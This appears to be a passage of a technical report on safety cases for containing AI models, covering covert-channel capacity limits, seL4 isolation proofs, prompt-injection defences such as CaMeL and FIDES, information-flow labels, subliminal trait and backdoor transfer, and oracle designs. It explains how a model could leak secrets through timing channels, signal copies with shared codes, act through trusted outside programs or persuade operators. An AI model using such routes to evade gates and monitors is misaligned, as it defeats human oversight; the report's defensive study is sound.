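### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Defense Department published the Orange Book in August 1983 and adopted it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. The book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* discusses how much capacity is too much. The table gives the guideline's three thresholds and what each rate would allow. The last column assumes a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each, or 2 terabytes.

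| Rate | Orange Book guidance | Total per day | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | "High" above this rate | 1.08 megabytes | 2.6 seconds | About 5,000 years |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this rate in most settings | 10.8 kilobytes | 4 minutes 16 seconds | About 500,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditable above this rate, wherever possible | 1.08 kilobytes | 43 minutes | About 5 million years |

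The guideline set its highest threshold at roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, on the grounds that a system hardly deserves to be called "secure" if information can leak as fast as an ordinary device displays it. The threshold of one bit per second reflects the drawbacks of slowing channels that are deeply embedded in a system's design. Both thresholds are judgements about what was reasonable for 1980s computers and aren't based on estimates of the harm a leak could do, so a safety case can't simply cite them as safe limits.

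A side channel limited to one bit per second can carry 86,400 bits a day, or 10.8 kilobytes, which is enough for about 1,800 words of plain English text. That limit would protect the model's weights very well but would hardly protect a cryptographic key, which is far smaller.

If the sender and receiver share a code, *k* bits are enough to pick out one of 2ᵏ prepared messages, however long each message is. Three bits can select one of 8 instructions, and 20 bits can select one of more than a million. Two copies of the same model might even settle on the same code without communicating, since they would tend to reason alike.

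A single bit may be enough to cause an effect, for example when the receiver is already prepared to make a payment and only needs to know when. Capacity measures how many alternatives a signal can distinguish, which has little to do with how much harm it can cause. A limit on capacity is therefore good evidence that a large secret is safe, but weak evidence that nobody will act on a signal.

For actions, it is usually better to limit what the receiver can do. Suppose the program that rents servers is limited to five extra ones at £2 an hour each. The model can then cause at most £240 of extra spending a day, whatever the capacity of the channel. The shop can record this as a residual path and decide whether the amount is acceptable.

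### What the seL4 proof covers

A proof can replace the search for storage channels inside an operating system's kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core, that can divide a computer into isolated partitions. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of intransitive noninterference. Even if all the software running on top of the kernel is hostile and cooperates to break the policy, one partition cannot learn another's contents through the kernel's storage unless the policy allows it.

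The work also uncovered channels, because the proof could not be completed while they remained. Some, including one that arose from how the kernel deletes objects, surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. Murray and colleagues mostly dealt with these channels by restricting how the system may be set up, and proved that the restrictions were sufficient. The project took about 51 person-months, in addition to about 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel works correctly.

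The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and the kernel's few hundred lines of assembly code work correctly. It also assumes that all device interrupts except the timer's are off, and that devices do not write directly to memory. The original proof assumed a correct compiler too, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* no longer lists this as a requirement on some types of processor. A later announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, reports that the confidentiality proof now extends to 64-bit Arm processors under the current list of assumptions.

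Most machines that run large models don't meet these conditions, because they normally use many processors and accelerators with direct memory access. A developer could more plausibly use seL4 on a small machine that runs the gate and the executor.

Timing is the most important exclusion. The formal model of the hardware does not represent detailed timing, so the proof does not cover most timing channels. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data, so one program's activity can change how fast another runs. Murray and colleagues concluded that on ordinary hardware, the best anyone can expect is to reduce these channels' capacity.

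Researchers at UNSW Sydney are trying to close this gap with an approach they call time protection. The operating system gives each program its own part of a cache or, where it can't, clears the cache between programs and waits until a fixed time before continuing. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that the mainstream processors tested lacked some of the necessary features, so some channels could not be closed. An experimental processor now has those features. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), a September 2026 update, reports that the time protection proof was still unfinished and that the original approach had caused more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs. *Time Protection* (Trustworthy Systems) calls timing channels the last fundamentally unsolved security problem in operating systems.

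Even a finished proof would cover only the channels that its model of the hardware includes. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads and fails to clear. Programs could pass information through these registers, and the proof might still hold. The seL4 project accepts that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute".

### Refusals and response times

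A gate can leak information to the model, because its decisions depend on facts that the model may not be allowed to know. Suppose the shop's gate refuses any refund above a customer's confidential limit. Each decision then reveals whether the proposed amount exceeds that limit. A yes or no carries at most one bit, but ten of them can distinguish 1,024 possible limits. He and Yu's gate has a similar weakness if the model learns of its refusals, because those refusals depend on server details hidden from the model.

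The time a decision takes can also reveal information. Some tiers of the OpenParallax gate take much longer than others, so the delay gives a clue to how closely the gate examined the action. Making every decision take as long as the slowest would hide this, but it would slow down all the agent's work.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses such leaks formally. It compares a real agent, which fixes its plan before reading any untrusted content, with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in the content. The attacker writes some of that content and observes the messages that reach him. The real agent is relatively secure if the attacker can tell two secrets apart only where he could also do so with the reference agent. An assistant that is supposed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting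 can pass this test, but it fails if an attacker can trick it into adding a password-reset code.

As soon as an agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor can permanently withdraw every tool that a hidden instruction could call. Dongol's main theorem is that an agent with such a monitor is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and that the model's choice of when to obey does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

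Requiring approval of one exact action, as a careful executor does, doesn't remove the timing channel. When a user approves the exact text of a reply, the monitor lets out nothing else. The attacker receives the same text in every case, so the agent is relatively secure against someone who reads only the text. But the reply's timing can depend on whether a private value matches that text, so an attacker who measures time may learn something.

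The theorems apply only if the deployment meets seven assumptions, one of which is complete mediation. Two others concern what the attacker can observe:

- Silent denials means that a refused request has no effect the attacker can see. An error message, a public log or a visible count of requests could violate this. Dongol defines a separate kind of attacker for systems whose refusals are visible.
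- Limited observation means that the attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. For the main theorem, he must not see their timing either. Even showing the user a reply can violate this, if the reply loads an image from the attacker's server.

A working business will find it hard to stay silent, because it will eventually have to tell a customer that the gate refused their refund. Another limitation is that the main theorem compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between consecutive untrusted reads, so it doesn't cover what a real recipient might learn by counting messages.

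Another of Dongol's theorems shows that a limit on what an attacker can learn from the reference agent also applies to any relatively secure agent. Let δ be a function of the secret, such as its first digit. If two secrets with the same δ always look the same to an attacker of the reference agent, they also look the same to an attacker of any relatively secure agent. A developer can therefore establish the limit for the simpler reference agent, where hidden instructions play no part.

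Relative security doesn't limit the number of bits that can leak in a single run. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether his one guess at a secret is right, while the real agent can be tricked into sending the whole secret. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two secrets, there is some guess that would have let the attacker tell them apart using the reference agent. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this real agent, but he doesn't cover side channels such as processor timing, or quantitative guarantees in general, so the safety case still needs its own estimate of channel capacity.

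### Stating the bound

For most deployments, the safety case can only claim a bound on the channels that somebody has found. If these have capacities *C*₁ to *Cₙ* and the claim covers *T* seconds, together they carry at most

*B* = *T* × (*C*₁ + … + *Cₙ*).

Suppose the shop knows of three timing channels to the outside, with capacities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 bits per second. Over 30 days, they can together carry up to about 674,000 bits, or 84 kilobytes. The shop can compare this limit with the size of the secrets it wants to protect. A customer's address is perhaps 100 bytes, so the channels could leak more than 800 addresses, and the shop would probably have to slow or remove the largest channel.

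The figure can be too low if engineers estimate a channel's capacity by trying it out, because someone else may find a more efficient way to use the channel. An upper limit based on the design, such as the number of different times at which a reply can leave, is safer. The case should also specify the hardware and configuration it covers, since a new processor or another program on the same machine can add a channel. It has to state the assumption that no important channel is missing from the list, and support it by describing how the analysts searched.

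## Software and models that use the AI's outputs

Limits on side channels achieve little if programs act on the text that the gate openly releases. For example, the online shop's billing program issues a refund when it receives the label "charged twice". The same label has no effect when it appears on the support team's screen, so nobody could predict the refund from the label alone.

### How data becomes an action

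A program can run an AI's output as code or extract values from it that affect a decision. A language model can also treat a sentence in the output as an instruction and follow it. The shop might have programs and models that use outputs in all of these ways.

| What the model writes | What reads it later | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A script that adds up the day's sales | A scheduler that runs every script in a folder | The script runs with the scheduler's credentials |
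| A line in a configuration file | The payment service, when it next restarts | The limit on refunds goes up |
| A support ticket marked "urgent" | A program that gives credit to urgent cases | A customer receives money |
| A new address in the customer database | The warehouse system | A parcel goes to that address |
| A message about a complaint | A second AI agent that can issue refunds | The agent treats the message as a request |
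| Replies to customers | A program that trains the shop's next model | The new model picks up habits from the old one |

Software or a model that reads the AI's output acts with its own credentials, which may be much broader than the AI's, and it may act months later. A reviewer who approves an output at release is judging what every program and model she knows about will do with it, and she will miss what the others do.

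A sandbox around the model doesn't stop trusted software outside it from acting on the model's outputs. In July 2026, security researchers found that trusted programs outside the sandboxes of four popular coding agents acted on files that the agents were allowed to write, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

### Carrying a label with the data

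Information-flow control tracks where data came from, even after the data changes form. Suppose the model M at the water plant enters "filter 2 out of service, 14 June" in the schedule file.

1. The system labels the entry {M}, because M wrote it. Readings from the plant's own meters have an empty label.
2. The scheduling program P calculates a new dose from the entry and a flow reading. A result takes on the labels of all its inputs, so if *y* depends on *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then ℓ(*y*) = ℓ(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ ℓ(*xₙ*). The new dose therefore has the label {M}, although M never mentioned a dose.
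3. The label stays with the dose in every file and message that contains it.
4. The dosing controller C refuses any dose labelled {M} until a check has approved it. The check might compare the entry with a sensor on filter 2 that M cannot influence. If they agree, the check removes the label for this one change, a step that engineers call endorsement.

The labels show where a review is needed, and the review happens at the endorsement. The labels also let C accept an unlabelled command from the operator immediately, which would not be possible if every command had to be checked. But the label is lost when the operator reads the data and enters a command himself, so a dose he enters after reading M's report looks the same as one he chose independently.

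Labels can also miss an effect that comes from something not happening. Suppose an engineer enters a filter closure that would make P lower the dose, but M deletes the entry. P then sends no command, so C has nothing to refuse, and the dose stays too high. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, because the information is carried by whether a step happens rather than by a value. The plant could deal with it by having P send C a dose every day, changed or not, so that C always receives a labeled dose.

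Language models make labelling harder because they mix together everything they read. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), labels can get lost when a model paraphrases and combines its inputs, while treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could block much of an agent's useful work. Suppose a tenth of a company's documents are labelled untrusted, and a model summarises ten chosen at random. If one untrusted source makes the whole summary untrusted, the chance that the summary gets the label is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A summary of ten such summaries would almost certainly get it too.

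Zou and colleagues describe the same trade-off for an agent's memory. Labelling a whole session never misses an influence, but it lets a single web page taint everything the agent remembers from that session. Labelling each memory separately is far more practical, but an attacker may obscure which source a memory came from. They chose separate labels and rely on their kernel checks to catch what the labels miss.

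The labels also have to last from one session to the next. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for AI agents that stores each label with the file itself. The shell records every file a command opens and every server it contacts, combines their labels, and applies the result to everything the command writes. If a command in a later session reads one of the written files, it inherits that file's label. This is cautious, since the shell counts a file as an influence even if the command opened it without reading it.

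Kim and colleagues compared their shell with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. The shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on a set of 17 office tasks, and 22.5 times fewer on a standard set of programming tasks. However, the agent completed fewer tasks with the shell than with the sandbox, by 7.9 percentage points on the office tasks and 9.7 on the programming tasks.

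The labels also need protection. *MemLineage* (2026) criticises an earlier system for storing labels without a cryptographic safeguard, because anyone who can write to the memory store can then relabel its entries. Whatever stores and updates the labels is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 apply these ideas to AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposed FIDES. Both aim to stop prompt injection, so their labels mark text from outside.

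In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted material. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and keeps a tag on every value. An instruction hidden in an e-mail can change the value of a variable but cannot add a step to the plan.

FIDES lets its planning model choose each step as it goes. When a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. If the planner looks at the contents directly, their label applies to the whole conversation. Before each tool call, FIDES checks that any action with consequences comes from a trusted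 conversation and that information goes only to people its label permits to read it.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to summarize three e-mails and send the summary to a colleague. The isolated model writes the summary, and the planner sends it without reading it. FIDES can require that the choice of recipient be trusted while letting the message contain untrusted text. This protects the first agent's decision, but the colleague's AI agent may read the message and follow instructions in it.

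Both designs stop nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. The table shows results from three sources. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full set. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI.

| Source | Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
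|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | FIDES | 0 | 50% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | CaMeL without policy checks | 1 of 240 | 67% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | CaMeL with policy checks | 0 of 231 | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | RANDORI | 2 of 432 | 75% |

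The completion rates for FIDES and the undefended agent are simple averages over AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The banking test has only 16 tasks, each run three times, so small differences in those rows mean little.

Reported completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its rate on AgentDojo at 67 per cent, while the *Kairos* comparison gave 38.0 per cent. The tests used different models, policies and adaptations, which probably explains much of the spread. Better models also raise completion rates. FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

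In the test that gave FIDES its zero, Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. The result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test whether a developer who didn't know the attacks would have labelled the right fields.

Much of the lost work consists of tasks that require the agent to act on data it reads. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes, as its policy intends. RANDORI recovers some of this work through endorsement, which lets its planning model declare, before it reads any outside data, that a certain file may influence a payment. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75 to 62.5 per cent with one model and from 64.6 to 54.2 per cent with another. Both successful attacks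 on RANDORI were on a task in which the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and an attacker controlled the file. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot prevent such attacks, because the harmful payment follows the route that the user authorised.

Both designs leave some flows untracked. Costa and colleagues exclude implicit flows from their confidentiality guarantee because covering them would effectively bar the agent from any publicly visible action after it read a secret. Garby and colleagues found that secrets could leak from CaMeL through implicit flows and a part of the software that its tracking didn't cover. They built RANDORI on their own small programming language, with a machine-checked proof that labels follow the data through any program an agent writes in that language.

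Neither design can be used for complete mediation without changes. CaMeL and FIDES trust the planning model's decisions as long as it has read only trusted text. A safety case that doesn't trust the model has to label everything the model writes as untrusted, including a plan based only on the user's request. Every action with consequences then needs an endorsement from something other than the model, whereas in RANDORI the endorsement comes from the model itself. *SafeFlow* (2026) has a suitable rule that lets a model's explanation count as evidence but never clear a label. These stricter requirements probably make the completion rates in the table too optimistic for this use.

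### Messages between agents

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one agent delegates tasks to others, each protected by CaMeL. They found that text that one agent had correctly treated as untrusted could reach the next as part of its instructions. They also proved that in any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes only that users can ask for fairly ordinary combinations of steps.

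One remedy splits each message into two parts. The first holds instructions, which the interpreter rejects if they depend on anything a tool returned. The second holds data, which keeps its labels when it is sent. The receiving agent can pass this data to its tools but never to its planning model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the split messages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the test can't show what the new protocol adds for that model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

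Untrusted data can still influence what happens under this protocol. If a plan allows two next steps depending on what a tool returns, whoever controls the tool's answer can choose between them. The safety case therefore has to show that every branch of a plan is acceptable, not only the one the user expects.

### Three places for the check

A check at release examines the output before anything else can read it. Flowsh does this for files by keeping a command's changes in a separate layer and applying them to the real files only if the label permits it or the user approves. The developer can list sensitive files, such as those that other programs run automatically, and require a trusted label for any change to them. Programs outside the shell read the released files without checking labels, so the protection depends on that list being complete. CaMeL has a similar gap. As Tallam and Miller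 point out, it checks what goes into tools but not the agent's final answer, which another program may read.

A check at the point of use applies to the action itself. At the shop, this is the billing program's payment rather than the complaint label. Such a check also covers outputs that nobody recognised as outputs. However, every program that can cause a protected effect needs one, and some of those programs may belong to other companies.

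The remaining option is to restrict outputs to forms that can't carry instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a model that reads untrusted text can pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to a model that acts. In the paper's shopping agent, the first model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The acting model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. Two scores carry at most 2 × log₂ 11, or about 6.9 bits, which is too little for a hidden instruction. The method reduced successful attacks to zero in this agent and two others, one that arranged meetings and one that fixed software bugs.

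This works only if numbers have a limited range, because a long enough number can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason. The restriction also discards information. Their bug-fixing agent receives only the type of bug and the lines of code that may be involved, and never reads the bug report.

A more serious limitation for a safety case is that a value can do harm without containing an instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading values from their threat model, so they don't claim to prevent a reviewer from getting the first model to return a false score of 10. FIDES can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence an action, on the grounds that one bit is unlikely to carry an attack. This is reasonable if a language model reads the answer, but not if a program opens a valve whenever the answer is "yes".

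### A new reader of the schedule file

The water plant shows how these options work when a system changes. Suppose the plant has checks at the dosing controller C and the manual valve V, which together cut every path from M to the water, W. The plant then installs a booster pump, B, further along the pipe. B's controller reads the schedule file S and adds up to 1 milligram of chlorine per litre while a filter is out of service.

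The new path, M–S–B–W, passes through neither C nor V. Nobody has changed M, the file or either check, but the claim that M cannot change the dose without approval is now false. The safe limit of 4 milligrams per litre no longer holds either. If *b* is the dose from the booster, the existing limits on the pump and the valve now guarantee only that

*p* + *v* + *b* ≤ 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

Reviewing each schedule entry at release would not have prevented this. An engineer who approved the closure of filter 2 in May was thinking of P, which makes a small adjustment for it. In June the same entry makes B add a full milligram. A computer search for open paths could report that the path is covered because it passes through a checkpoint at S, although nobody considered the booster when approving the entry. Restricting each entry to a filter number, a date and a status from a fixed list doesn't help either,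 because B still reads a valid entry and adds the chlorine.

A check at B closes the path if someone remembers to install it. Labels make forgetting less dangerous, but only if B's controller rejects labelled data by default, and a controller bought from an outside supplier probably won't recognise the labels. The plant can instead make the file readable only through a small service that gives entries to registered programs. B then gets no schedule until an engineer registers it, and the plant can require a new search for open paths before each registration. The weak point is copies of the file, because a program can read last night's backup without contacting the service. Maintaining the safety case includes keeping the register accurate.

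### When another model trains on the outputs

The shop might also use its model's old replies to train a newer model. Reviewers could read every reply and find nothing wrong, and the new model might still acquire a trait from the old one. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through instructions or further training.
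2. The teacher produces material unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers discard any examples with formatting faults or a possible link to the trait.
4. They use the rest to train a "student" that starts from the same base model as the teacher.
5. They ask the student questions that would reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes gives the teacher's answer, even though its training data never mentioned animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes later work that traced the signal to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or digits. Hiding those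 positions from the student mostly removed the effect. A reviewer would have no reason to notice them, because each choice looks normal by itself.

Models can pass on more than preferences in this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters. The researchers removed everything related to that task from the teacher's other outputs, and a student trained on what was left still acquired some of the ability. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger, can transfer. A trait may also change when it transfers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student may favour a colour that is related to its teacher's but different. Testing a student only for the teacher's known traits could therefore miss a trait the student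 has acquired.

In the original work, a preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits did pass between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. That explanation is hard to test on the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. These experiments measure what student models answer or predict, not whether a deployed system causes harm.

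Defences are still partial. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry a trait, the method keeps it from showing in the student model's behaviour, but does not stop the student from learning the trait from any one of those datasets.

For a safety case, it is more cautious to extend the label to training. If M's outputs helped train a new model, everything the new model writes carries the label {M}, and its actions need the same review as M's. This matters most for the gate. Suppose the shop uses M's old replies to train the language model that judges refunds, starting from the same base model as M. The judge might then share M's blind spots, and the shop could no longer count it as an independent check on M. Training the judge on data from other sources would avoid the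 problem. Starting the judge from a different base model would probably reduce it, but the later results on transfer between models make that a weaker safeguard.

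## People who act on the AI's advice

A language model with no tools, credentials or network connection can still affect the world if someone acts on its answers. At the water plant, the operator may raise the chlorine dose because M's daily report recommends it.

Isolation can't close this path, because the operator acts with his own hands and login, and the plant runs M partly so that he will read what it writes. Researchers call an AI system confined to answering questions an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a capable one might persuade its users to give it more control. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a similar 2012 argument that isolation guarantees little if the oracle's aims conflict with those of its users.

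M can also cause harm without bad aims. If it misestimates the flow of water and recommends too much chlorine, the operator may enter the same wrong dose. Hazard analysts who use STPA put the operator on the diagram as a controller, which shows the path from M's advice to the water but doesn't block it. A developer can review each answer before releasing it, restrict what answers can contain, or add a check where the person acts.

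### Reviewing the release of an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats releasing an answer as an action with consequences. Its proposed design, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor, a model that estimates how probable statements are and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. Before an answer goes out, a guardrail in the surrounding code uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a named harm if the system releases the answer with its probability if the system stays silent.

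Let H be the harm, *c* the context, *q* the answer and Q(H | …) the Predictor's estimate. The log-odds of a probability *p* are logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The guardrail computes

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | *c*, release *q*) − logit Q(H | *c*, withhold *q*))

and withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the developer chooses. Suppose H is "the chlorine exceeds 4 milligrams per litre this month" and α is 0.01. If the Predictor puts the harm at 1 per cent without today's report and 1.5 per cent with it, Δ is about 0.41 and the report stays unread. If the report raises the estimate only to 1.005 per cent, Δ is about 0.005 and the operator gets to read it.

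A second limit, A<sub>safe</sub>, caps the rise in the log-odds of H from everything the system releases during the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. The gap between the two limits is large. If the effects of separate answers add up, 1,000 releases at 0.01 each allow a total rise of 10, which multiplies the odds of the harm by about 22,000. Odds of one in a million become about one in 45. If the developer sets A<sub>safe</sub> at 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about 11 per cent, each of the 1,000 releases may add only 0.0001. That would raise a 1 per cent probability of harm to 1.0001 per cent. Nobody could check such a fine estimate against events, even if the Predictor's estimates are generally accurate.

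Whether effects add up is an open question. Bengio and colleagues leave it to whoever builds a system to establish how the effects of single releases combine. Once that rule is known, they suggest dividing up A<sub>safe</sub> with either a fixed threshold per release or a running budget. Simple addition can underestimate the total. Suppose M writes on Monday that the chlorine meter is reading too high, and on Tuesday that the operator should open the valve. Neither answer does much alone, because Monday's gives him no reason to touch the valve, and after reading only Tuesday's he would look at the meter and stop. After reading both, he may open the valve and ignore the meter. The guardrail can catch this on Tuesday if the context *c* includes Monday's answer, but the definition does not require *c* to include it.

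The method also assumes that withholding a report is safe. If M's report is the only warning that a pump has failed, withholding it could cause the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis. Their safety theorem covers harm from hidden goals that a Predictor might acquire in training. It excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes may well be the more common problem for a plant whose operators take an AI's advice.

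The choice of H limits how far the guardrail can support a claim of complete mediation. The plant can define H as an excessive dose, but it can't usefully define H as "the operator changes the dose without approval", because every useful recommendation makes that more likely and the guardrail would withhold them all. The guardrail can therefore support a claim that M's advice seldom leads to a dangerous dose, but the path through the operator remains a residual path, and the bound on its risk is another model's estimate.

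### Forecasts that change the outcome

Advice often includes a forecast, and a forecast can change the events it describes. Researchers call this performative prediction. If M predicts that chlorine will run low by evening, the operator raises the dose and prevents the shortage. A forecast that a company will do well can come true because investors believe it.

Bengio and colleagues want a released forecast to remain the Predictor's forecast after it takes the release into account:

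*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, release *q*),

where *y* is the event in question and *x* the information given. A simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows what this kind of consistency can involve. Once a forecast of a company's profit is public, the company makes 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the public forecast is 6, so that forecast is wrong. The only consistent forecast solves *q* = 4.2 + 0.6*q*, which gives 10.5. It is perfectly accurate, yet 4.5 of the 10.5 exists only because of the forecast. A test of accuracy would not reveal that influence.

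Sometimes several forecasts are consistent, and choosing one also determines which future becomes likely. Bengio and colleagues require the code around the Predictor to make that choice using explicit, audited rules, for example preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. In a safety case, this choice counts as an action and belongs in the inventory.

Armstrong and O'Rourke instead try to remove the oracle's interest in its readers. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

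1. The oracle gives an answer *o* to a question whose true result, F, a machine can later measure.
2. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward and then shows people the answer.
3. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process waits for F and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for instance with −(F − *o*)².

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Its best answer is the expected value of F if the answer stays hidden. For the company above, that value is 6. In the simulation, a small neural network learned to forecast 26 invented companies this way. Its error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. Operators might prefer such forecasts, since they usually want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

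The cases in which the oracle's answer is hidden must actually occur, and their results must be measured. Nobody may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the world the oracle imagines while planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests asking for predictions about a world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence.

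All of these designs address the oracle's motives, and they work only if training produces a system that cares about the intended reward and nothing else. The operator still reads the forecast and changes the dose, so the path from the oracle's output to a real-world effect is as open as before.

### Short answers and fixed questions

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers its developers believe are safe. If M can say only "raise", "hold" or "lower", each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, too few to convey an argument, a threat or a remark about the valve.

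But "raise" can be the wrong answer, and the operator may follow it, so the plant has to make each permitted answer tolerable even when wrong. It could define "raise" as an increase of 0.1 milligrams per litre, at most once a day. It would then take ten wrong answers in a row from M to bring the dose from 3 to the limit of 4, giving staff ten days to notice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. In their example, developers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half, they have no evidence that the combined message is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the developers can judge and reward the first oracle's answer before they consult the second. Each oracle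 must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Even then, people read the answers, so self-fulfilling ones remain possible, and the worst questions are those where naming an outcome is enough to make it likely.

For questions of fact, a developer can prevent the model from producing the answer. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system for querying company databases in which a language model may help interpret the question but never produces the figure. If the plant's operator asks how much chlorine "we got through last week", the model might turn this into "total chlorine dosed by all pumps, Monday to Sunday". The operator confirms this reading, and an ordinary program calculates the total. If the request matches none of the questions the program can answer, the system declines to answer.

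Wu calls this structural abstention. The more common approach, statistical abstention, lets a model produce an answer and then estimates whether to trust it, so its safety depends on the estimate. Structural abstention needs no estimate, because the system has no way to express an answer to an unsupported question. Wu also suggests applying the rule to actions, which gives the separation architecture.

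The evidence for the pattern is mostly argument. Wu bases it on a system that ran in production for two years but gives no performance figures. A system built this way can't answer "what should I do about filter 2?", which is the sort of question the operator most needs help with. It also relies on him to notice when the confirmation describes the wrong question. Even a correct figure can mislead him. A model that suggests questions could steer him toward the one pump whose readings look low, and a model that writes the sentence around the figure could call a normal reading "worrying". Where the figure might prompt a protected action, a fixed template is safer than a sentence from the model.

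### How often people follow wrong advice

These restrictions matter largely because people do not reliably spot bad advice. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades as automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military. The review distinguished complacency (a tendency to rely on automated advice) from bias (adopting advice without independently checking it), and attributed both to how people divide their attention.

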